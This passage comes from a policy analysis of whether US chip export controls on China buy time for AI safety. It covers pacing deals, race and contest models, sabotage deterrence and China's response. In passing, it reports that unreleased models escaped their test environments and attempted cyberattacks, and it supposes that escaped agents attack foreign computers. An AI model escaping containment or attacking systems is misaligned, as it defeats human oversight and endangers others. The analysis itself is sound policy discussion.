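| No lead | 24 months | 24 months |

If detecting and responding to a violation takes a year, both countries are safe without the controls. With the controls, the United States is safer, but China could detect a violation too late. The 24-month threshold is invented. A follower short of chips would also respond more slowly than the table assumes, so its position would be worse than the table shows.

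The controls make a freeze easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing, so whether they help depends on which government is the obstacle. Americans who oppose slowing down usually say that China would overtake them, and a longer lead addresses that concern. But it doesn't reassure Chinese officials who fear that the Americans will cheat.

### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling, which would slow China against its will, to get a pacing deal that binds both countries, although they accept that China will refuse to stay in second place permanently. They wrote in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace and unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

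Their premise limits what such a deal could contain. Under a speed limit that halved both countries' rate of progress, China would need 36 months to do the work that now puts it 18 months behind, and it would stay second for as long as the deal lasted. If both countries instead agreed to a ceiling at the level the American lab reaches in month 24, the Chinese lab would get there by month 42, or sooner if the United States eased the controls, and the two would then be level.

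In such a bargain, China would stop trying to overtake the United States and let outsiders check that it had stopped. The United States would end the throttling and, under a ceiling, give up its whole lead. Those are large concessions, and an American government would presumably make them only if it thought that continuing was dangerous for the United States too.

The United States has the means to make the threat. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, points out that five companies, all American or from allied countries, make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. American rules can therefore cover almost any advanced chip, whoever designs it. It is less clear that the United States would carry out the threat, because doing so would cost American companies sales and invite Chinese retaliation.

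A threat also has to come with a believable promise to relent if China signs. If China expects the United States to hold it back either way, it gains nothing by signing. Amodei's proposals have this weakness as an offer to Beijing, since they combine pacing with continued export controls. The H200 licences also gave Beijing some reason to expect that the United States would keep selling it chips without a deal.

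Even if the threat were credible, the plan could fail because China might endure the shortage and make its own chips, or because the two sides might find no way to verify the limits. Timing is also a problem, since McGuire expects a halt to exports to take a few years to have its full effect. The quickest threat was to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, which works at once. The United States began restricting these rentals in November without asking for a pacing deal in return, although it could still offer to relax the rule.

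If the threat of throttling works, the United States never has to carry it out, so there is no delay and all the benefit comes from the agreement. The proposal therefore supports having the power to impose strict controls, but it doesn't show that the year of delay they would produce is valuable.

### Whether chips are worth bargaining with

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers increasingly improve models through better methods, not just more chips, as DeepSeek did. It also says that it matters how quickly a country puts AI to use, as well as who builds the best model. It recommends adding other controls, such as limits on large training runs and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

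The commentary is about whether controls can hold China back, not about a pacing deal, but its points affect how much leverage the controls provide. Smuggling weakens that leverage most, because Beijing has little reason to make concessions for chips that its companies can buy on the grey market. The point about efficiency is weaker, because a lab that gets more out of each chip may want more chips, and McGuire notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese government all complain of a shortage of compute.

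Chatham House also criticises Washington's inconsistency, and the record supports that criticism. In July 2025 the United States reversed its ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and the administration presented the move as something to bargain with, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. The next month it obtained money by allowing Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell such chips to China if they gave 15% of the revenue to the US Treasury, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026).

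The H200 decision in December followed the same pattern. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China for it, and that he had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering any chips. The United States has now eased its controls twice without getting any restraint on AI in return. Washington apparently never asked for such restraint, so this doesn't prove that the leverage was worthless.

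China's response to the H200 offer is more worrying for supporters of the leverage theory. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips. If Beijing won't take H200s when it can simply buy them, it is unlikely to accept inspectors to get them. Better chips might tempt it more. The companies that had been renting American chips abroad evidently wanted them, whatever their government's plans.

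According to Rhodium Group, opponents of strict controls are betting instead that China will be easier to influence if it depends on American chips, since it would then have more to lose from a cut-off than if it had learned to do without them. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply, and in the meantime the sales shorten the delay.

### Mallaby and McGuire

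The journalist Sebastian Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but has since come to doubt them. He explained why to McGuire on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. Mallaby thinks the Biden administration had to choose between trying to keep powerful AI from China and working with China to keep it from terrorists and rogue states. In his view, it could not do both, because a country denied chips would not help police everyone else.

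Mallaby's model for cooperation is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave countries access to civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build weapons. In the AI version, the United States and China would agree that powerful open-weight models are too dangerous to release, and would supply AI to countries that accepted the same rule. He argues that a US-only ban would be pointless because Chinese developers would keep releasing such models. Together, the two countries control most of what other developers need.

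McGuire argued that managing AI jointly with China would be much riskier than keeping a large American lead. He said the Biden administration had considered cooperation and rejected it, partly because Chinese officials see arms control as a trick that helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union. He expected that under joint management the United States would give its technology away and then lose. He wanted the longest possible lead, which he thought worth having with or without an intelligence explosion. The controls are therefore a poor example of leverage so far, because their designers did not intend to trade them for a slowdown.

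McGuire doesn't rule out agreements, though. He has worked on nuclear arms control, and cites the locks the United States developed to stop anyone from arming a stolen nuclear weapon. The United States quietly cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks during the Cold War, since neither wanted a rogue officer to launch a strike. No government wants AI that makes biological weapons easy to build either, so McGuire thinks China could agree to limits on it even while competing fiercely with the United States. He sees no need to offer China chips in exchange. He also asks what would happen if the United States fell behind and had to trust China to keep its word.

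This reply works well for shared dangers. It works less well for a general slowdown, because China would have to give up something it wants. Mallaby's ban on open-weight models falls in between, because it would make both countries safer from terrorists but Chinese companies would lose their main way of winning users abroad. McGuire's alternative, which needs no agreement, is to constrain Chinese developers directly, because they make the best open-weight models.

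Mallaby and McGuire also disagree about what China is willing to discuss. On a recent trip there, Mallaby found academics and company heads debating whether AI would follow human intentions, and he concluded that Washington is wrong to treat China as a monolith. He compared this with climate policy, where Americans had long dismissed China before it built solar panels and electric cars. McGuire replied that China also burns more coal every year. The diplomacy of autumn 2026 is better evidence of what Xi Jinping would sign than either man's argument.

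### What happened in autumn 2026

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter limits on chips for China. The Chinese commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei is openly trying to widen the American lead while accepting that a slowdown will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian, a governance researcher at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

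On 16 September the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, extended the charge to the other side of the American debate. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. There was some evidence for this, since the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had just said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium.

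These reactions support the view that linking pacing to chip controls discredits pacing in China. But they are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private, because a government that wants the controls lifted would complain about them anyway.

Few people expected a large agreement when Xi came to Washington later that month. The day before he arrived, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks might be possible. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that the two governments should at least discuss pacing, and suggested they start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

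During the state visit from 23 to 25 September, the US and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House uses its own term for AI, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

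If a swarm of escaped American agents attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked other systems over the summer, Washington could use a hotline to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But neither a hotline nor an exchange of views slows anyone down. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a dialogue in which each side shares its methods for dealing with specific risks, and says this would not be a negotiation.

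On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced the new limits on renting chips. The meeting still went ahead, though some might have expected the controls to damage trust. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he told CNBC no major military operation should begin without a human taking part.

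The official Chinese news agency's report, however, contains no military agreement (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong, 2026). In it, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had said much the same in Washington. Xi therefore named loss of control as a shared problem at two meetings in two months, but in Shenzhen he proposed no limit on how fast either country develops AI and no way to check that people stay in control.

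In Shenzhen, Trump called for more cooperation on AI, farm products and energy. He also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up basic safety limits, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese account confirms this. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open.

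Nobody appears to have credited the chip controls with any of these agreements. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for the lead would not affect it. He separately defended the lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models. The United States did not offer to ease its controls, and China did not accept any limit on its development, so there was no exchange of concessions that leverage from the controls could explain.

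The autumn's events are also a poor test of the opposite theory. They show that new controls need not prevent a small agreement, at least within a few days. But promising to keep humans in charge of major military operations is easy, since few generals want to hand those to a machine, and Xi and President Biden had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. A verified slowdown would need much more trust. The effects of the controls may also take longer to appear. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected them to strain relations, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

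Public positions suggest that Washington is at least as much of an obstacle to a broad agreement as Beijing. If so, more pressure on China would not remove the main obstacle. A longer lead might still help by making American leaders less afraid to slow down, but so far Bessent and Johnson have treated the lead as something to protect rather than use.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States once had a much longer lead, in atomic weapons, and tried to use it to get an agreement. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries themselves could pursue only harmless uses of atomic energy, so any country seen running a dangerous plant would already be breaking the rules.

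President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. Under the version he presented on 14 June 1946, violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only in stages and after the system of control was working.

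The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The negotiations continued for a long time without result.

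Historians disagree about whether better terms could have succeeded. Barton Bernstein argued in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither country was prepared to take the risks the other required. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. Others put more blame on Baruch's attack on the veto, or doubt that American officials wanted the Soviet Union to accept. The United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a few weeks after making its offer.

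From 1944, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's supply of uranium, which was the nuclear monopoly's equivalent of chip controls. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. The Soviet Union found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe its army occupied. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that overestimates its lead has little reason to improve its offer.

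The United States has one bargaining advantage today that it lacked in 1946. China still cannot make or buy enough advanced chips, whereas the Soviet Union could eventually find elsewhere anything the United States withheld. But the American lead in AI is only months, and AI is much harder to count than bombs or uranium mines.

The later history of arms control partly supports each theory. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, while the United States was still well ahead, which suggests that a follower will sign a limited deal. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If China also waits to catch up before accepting a serious limit on AI, a year of delay could postpone that agreement by a year.

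## Subtracting the cost of a faster race

The last step in calculating the value of the delay is to subtract C, the downsides of the controls. The downside critics usually name first is a faster race. They argue that a chip shortage makes China spend heavily on its own chips and models, American companies speed up to stay ahead, and both sides cut safety work to save time.

The running example has so far left out the harm from a faster race. It assumes that the American lab arrives in month 24 whatever happens to China, and that the Chinese lab arrives exactly 12 months later than it would have without controls. If the controls bring the American system forward to month 22, the researchers trying to make it safe lose two months. If the controls make China build chips faster, the delay will be shorter than 12 months. And if either side drops precautions, its system will be more dangerous.

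### How a lead can make a race safer

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

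Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below s − D, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). So it cuts its own safety to win only if

s − D > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore be as safe as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. When e is 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the allowed safety level from 0.4 to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%.

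The controls may raise enmity as well as the lead. The table shows how safe the leader can be for several combinations.

| Enmity | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the lead grows by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, the race becomes safer unless enmity also grows by half or more. In the running example, the controls triple the lead from six months to 18. If capability is proportional to months, enmity would have to more than triple before the controls did harm. Enmity that starts above a third cannot triple, because the model caps it at 1.

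Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Without that assumption, the leader's safety is limited by the rival with the lowest ratio of lead (D) to enmity (e). Suppose a second American lab is 0.1 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese lab is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.4, and the Chinese lab limits it further, to 0.2. Tripling the lead over the Chinese lab to 0.6 raises the leader's safety only to 0.4, the same as a lead of 0.4 would, because the American rival then sets the limit.

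The teams also have to know about the lead for it to affect how much care they take. It can be safer on average if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows the capabilities and about 67% if everybody does. The risk is higher when everybody knows because teams that can see they are nearly level take the least care.

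The hopeful result about leads depends on the model's assumption that a success is worth 1 whether the team wins by a day or by a decade. The leader can therefore use a longer lead only to improve safety. This amounts to setting p, the chance that anyone uses the time, to 1 when calculating the value of the delay.

### When a longer lead pays more

Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is beyond what safety research can handle. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a longer lead earns more. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

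In one of their examples, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the leader starts exactly at the limit of what is safe. It can keep racing, or slow to the safe pace, in which case the rival catches up and both continue safely together. With a lead of 0.1, their formulas give the leader a payoff of about 0.370 for slowing down and 0.345 for racing, so it slows down. With a lead of 0.4, the payoff for slowing down drops to 0.339 while the payoff for racing stays at 0.345, so it races.

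That is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. A leader that slows down gives up the extra profit from its lead in return for a safe future shared with an equal rival. A leader with a longer lead gives up more and waits longer. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the leader may pause if safety research is close behind, but races on forever if safety research is far behind.

In this example, the leader loses its lead by slowing down because the rival can still move at top speed, but chip controls limit the rival's speed. If a lack of chips kept China from advancing faster than safety research, the United States could slow to the safe pace and keep its whole lead. In this model, controls that slow China year after year are therefore more useful than a single setback of the same length.

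*Agreements Have a Clock* gives illustrative numbers for the benefit that a faster race would have to outweigh. In its baseline, the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and the chance of a catastrophe is 29%. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lowers that chance to 28% if the leader still pauses for 12 months, and to 24% if the leader extends the pause to 13.5 months, the longest pause that keeps it ahead.

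Most of that gain comes from using the extra time, as the claim about unused time predicts. But in the model, all danger ends once one country finishes, so delaying a Chinese system that arrives second cannot help. The follower's research programme is also fixed in advance. If the follower responded to the controls by investing enough to restore its speed, the whole gain would disappear.

### What a trailing rival does

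China's behavior when it is behind matters as much as the United States' behavior when it is ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when a state deploys a powerful technology before it knows how to do so safely. A state far behind is unlikely to win even if it takes that risk, so it waits. A state that has caught up knows more and can use a safer version. The most dangerous laggard is between these two, hostile to the leader and still capable enough to win by cutting corners. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

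So the same year of delay can make a race safer or more dangerous. The controls calm the race if an 18-month gap is hopeless for China, but make it more reckless if China would feel almost level at six months and desperate at 18. The model doesn't measure the gap in months, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. It does suggest that half-hearted controls may be the worst kind, and Rhodium Group considers muddled enforcement, somewhere between strict and loose, the most likely outcome.

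Economists who study contests often describe a discouragement effect. Once one side pulls ahead, the laggard eases off because it will probably lose, and the leader eases off because it can win with less effort. *To Fight or to Give Up?* models two players who can see each other's position and compete until a fixed deadline. They try hard while they are level, but their effort collapses once one takes the lead. If competition in AI worked like this, a longer American lead would slow both countries down.

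But the discouragement effect depends on the rules of the contest, and AI has no agreed deadline. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that the effect has no robust theoretical basis when players choose their effort only once. In some standard models, unequal players put in more total effort than equal ones. *Keep on Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) studies a series of contests in which each win gives an advantage in the next. It finds that there is always a stage at which the laggard tries harder than the leader, most likely when the laggard is far behind or the series is nearly over. So we can't tell from contest theory whether China would give up.

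*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some direct evidence on safety. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also paid more but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end.

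The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. The opponent's behaviour was a more reliable predictor. If the opponent had just made an unsafe move, the odds that a player would do the same were 80% to 90% higher.

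The effect of being ahead is not robust. When both players had played safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The effect disappeared for players who had just made an unsafe move. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI lab endangers everyone. Even if governments behave the same way, this gives mixed support to the controls, because the country they put ahead would become more careful and the country they put behind would become less careful.

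### Sabotage and force

A rival that cannot catch up may try to hold the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that other states would preventively sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome.

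*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such attacks might escalate, from hacking and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the factories and suppliers that produce chips. It cites as precedents the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's work on an atomic bomb and later US cyberattacks against the nuclear programmes of Iran (together with Israel) and North Korea.

A longer American lead could provoke an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders fear that the lead will become decisive, think an attack would halve the chance of that, and expect the attack to do them a fifth as much harm as a decisive lead would. They would then expect to gain by attacking if they put the chance of a decisive lead without an attack above 40%. Controls that raised their estimate from 30% to 50% would therefore give them a reason to attack.

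*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces an older argument, that a large lead keeps the peace, to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He held that when one side is much stronger, it doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. This may hold once the United States has a decisive advantage. It is less reassuring about the years before, when the weaker side can still act and expects its position to get worse.

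Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would deter both countries from bidding for dominance. If it did, a longer lead might slow the race, because the leader would hold back to avoid an attack. Critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the threat of retaliation, which this scheme lacks. The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the two sides would never settle into an equilibrium and would be more likely to miscalculate.

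In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on each side being able to see and disrupt the other's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that this might not last because companies are likely to get better at protecting their projects. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. The security that protects the lead from theft could therefore also take away a rival's less violent options.

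Taiwan adds to the danger because its factories make the most advanced AI chips. China would normally have a strong reason to keep those factories running, but the controls weaken that reason by denying China most of the factories' output.

Nobody can reliably quantify these effects. In the earlier exposure example, an unused year of delay reduced the risk of disaster by about one percentage point. That benefit would disappear if the longer lead raised the chance of an equally bad war by one percentage point.

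### How China responded

In mid-2025 the technology analyst Paul Triolo argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the idea of an AI arms race was becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. He pointed to the rise of DeepSeek and to efforts by the telecoms company Huawei to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He also noted Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Readers may want to take into account that the Asia Society's note to Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* describes him as a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group.

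Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted to make its own chips anyway. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, says that Xi's demand for technological self-reliance is long-standing Communist Party doctrine and not a response to American policy. The record supports this account of the goal. China set up the Big Fund, a national fund for its chip industry, in 2014. By mid-2022 SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, was already producing fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips.

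But China could have wanted self-reliance before October 2022 and still have tried harder afterwards. The growth of the Big Fund gives a rough estimate of that extra effort. Its rounds were about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation puts the 2024 round at roughly $47.5 billion. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also grown by 47%, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. By this estimate, the extra effort after the controls was about 44 billion yuan, or $6 billion.

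That is less than a tenth of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025, but it could be too low. The United States had sanctioned the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei before the 2019 round, so the earlier growth may also be partly a response to American policy. The fund is also only one way the Chinese state supports chipmakers. Private spending is even harder to interpret. Alibaba's three-year investment plan could be a response to the controls, or to the same demand for AI that has driven up spending in other countries.

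The controls may have helped Chinese chipmakers more by giving them customers than by attracting state money. A Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has to buy worse ones from Huawei, which it would otherwise have little reason to use, and help make those chips and their software usable. But the limits on chipmaking machines hold back the factories that would serve those customers, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Going by Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement would delay China about a year less by 2030 if its own chip production grows well than if it stays weak. If the controls themselves caused that growth, China's response to them would shorten the delay by that whole year.

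*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and that Chinese developers adapted by using permitted chips, better software and models that need less compute. DeepSeek, for instance, built its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's permitted H800 chips. American labs can use any of these methods that Chinese developers publish, and they have more chips to use them on, so this part of China's response could speed up AI development in both countries.

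Much of the response can no longer be reversed, as China's small orders for H200s suggest. Lifting the controls would not restore the trust that Chinese companies and officials had in foreign suppliers before 2022. For a decision about the next year of delay, C should therefore include only the *additional* effort that further controls would provoke. That could be small if China is already trying as hard as it can, or large if Chinese companies that still rent or smuggle American chips have to switch to domestic ones.

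*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), a September 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. It concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and it recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. The conclusion about lasting leadership does not count against a year of delay, which is temporary by definition. But the recommended investment could speed up American AI, which would also bring forward the first dangerous system.

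### Retaliation and lost sales

Triolo puts the cost to the global chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the lost income to hurt research budgets for a decade. If this is right, the cost is real, but it also gives less reason to fear a faster race, because chipmakers with less money for research would improve their chips more slowly, which would slow American AI too.

In CSIS's debate *Back & Forth 5*, one side calls the controls "a self-inflicted wound" because they make China less dependent on the American economy, which reduces American leverage. China has also used its own leverage. The Cairo Review notes that by May 2025 China had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for electric cars and many other products.

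That retaliation may have shortened the delay. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a truce in June 2025 in which China agreed to license rare-earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift its newest controls and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. So China could use its restrictions on rare earths to obtain chips. The truce lasted about three months, until a new American rule extended the controls to affiliates of restricted companies and set off another round of the dispute. An estimate of what stricter controls would achieve should allow for the chance that the United States will trade part of them away under pressure.

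### What drives American companies

The timing of American investment makes it hard to tell whether companies were reacting to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first controls. Any growth in spending after that could be due to demand for chatbots, rivalry between the companies that make them, or the contest with China.

Microsoft announced its $80 billion plan in early January 2025, more than two weeks before DeepSeek released R1 and surprised American investors, so that commitment did not depend on China catching up. If American spending mainly follows the gap with China, it should rise when the gap narrows and ease when export controls widen it. If it mainly follows domestic competition, the gap should make little difference, and a company should react more to a new Google data centre than to a new Moonshot model. Nobody appears to have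 tested this properly, for instance by comparing how spending plans change after Chinese and American model releases.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that domestic competition alone could produce a very fast race. In its model, three competing labs with no foreign rival take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A shared limit on their research would stretch this to 69 months.

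The labs race mainly because each wants to win customers by arriving first and each ignores part of the danger it creates for the others. On average, the contest for customers accounts for 44% to 65% of the extra catastrophe risk, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is. But Gan chose the strength of that contest so that the model would produce the 18-month race. The result shows that a race this fast can happen without a Chinese rival, but not that China has no effect on the real race.

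The controls may also speed up American labs more directly, by leaving them more chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States accounts for about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and China for about 10%. Suppose that without the controls China would have bought 20% and everyone else proportionally less, leaving the United States with 64%. The controls then halve China's compute and increase America's by an eighth. If compute doubles every year, this sets China back 12 months and moves the United States forward two months.

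In the running example, the American system would then arrive in month 22 instead of month 24, whether or not anyone in America feels threatened by China. Two months is probably too high, because chipmakers free to sell to China would have had a reason to increase production, and American companies would have lost fewer chips. But the shortage seems to be real, since the H200 rule makes exporters certify that American customers have enough supply. The controls leave room for a two-month slowdown, which would give the researchers their time back and still leave the American lab 18 months ahead, but someone would have to order it.

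A race can also weaken safety rules without changing anyone's spending. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters of racing commonly argue that stopping for safety checks leaves a country vulnerable. In September 2026 Trump answered Amodei's call for a slower pace by posting that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump and called slowing down self-sabotage.

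A longer lead should weaken this argument, because a country that is 18 months ahead has more time for safety checks than one that is six months ahead. But a longer lead may not persuade people like Leavy, who thinks a country can also win by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead in supplying these models and notes that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Controls that delay China's best models by a year would not necessarily change that, and politicians could still say that America is losing.

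## Estimating how likely the time is to be used: the record since October 2022

The calculation still needs p, the probability that somebody uses the year. The best evidence is what American companies and officials have done with their leads since October 2022. Critics often say they wasted them, which could mean that the controls leaked or came late and added little time, that they added time but nobody used it, or that the time came too early for anyone to use it well. A forecast has to distinguish these because a company that let spare months pass may well do so again, but we can't infer that about a company that never had them.

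### How much time there was

The complaint that the controls added too little time comes mainly from their supporters. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and now heads national security at Anthropic. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that the Biden administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough". He said its work with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan came too late to stop China from stockpiling chipmaking machines, and that Chinese companies could still use American compute and models through cloud services and foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic gains from tighter controls, but Chhabra was criticising a policy he had helped to make, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

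His figures give an idea of how much leaked. In late 2025 the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers made roughly a hundred times as many of them. If Chinese companies had had only domestic chips, the United States might have had hundreds of times as much compute as China. Rhodium Group estimates that it has about six times as much. Chinese production has grown since Chhabra testified, and many American-designed chips went to other countries, but chips that Chinese companies bought, rented or smuggled probably explain much of the difference.

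Even so, American labs had some time to spare. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Some of that lead would have existed without the controls, but its cause doesn't affect whether anyone was willing to use it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading lab did so.

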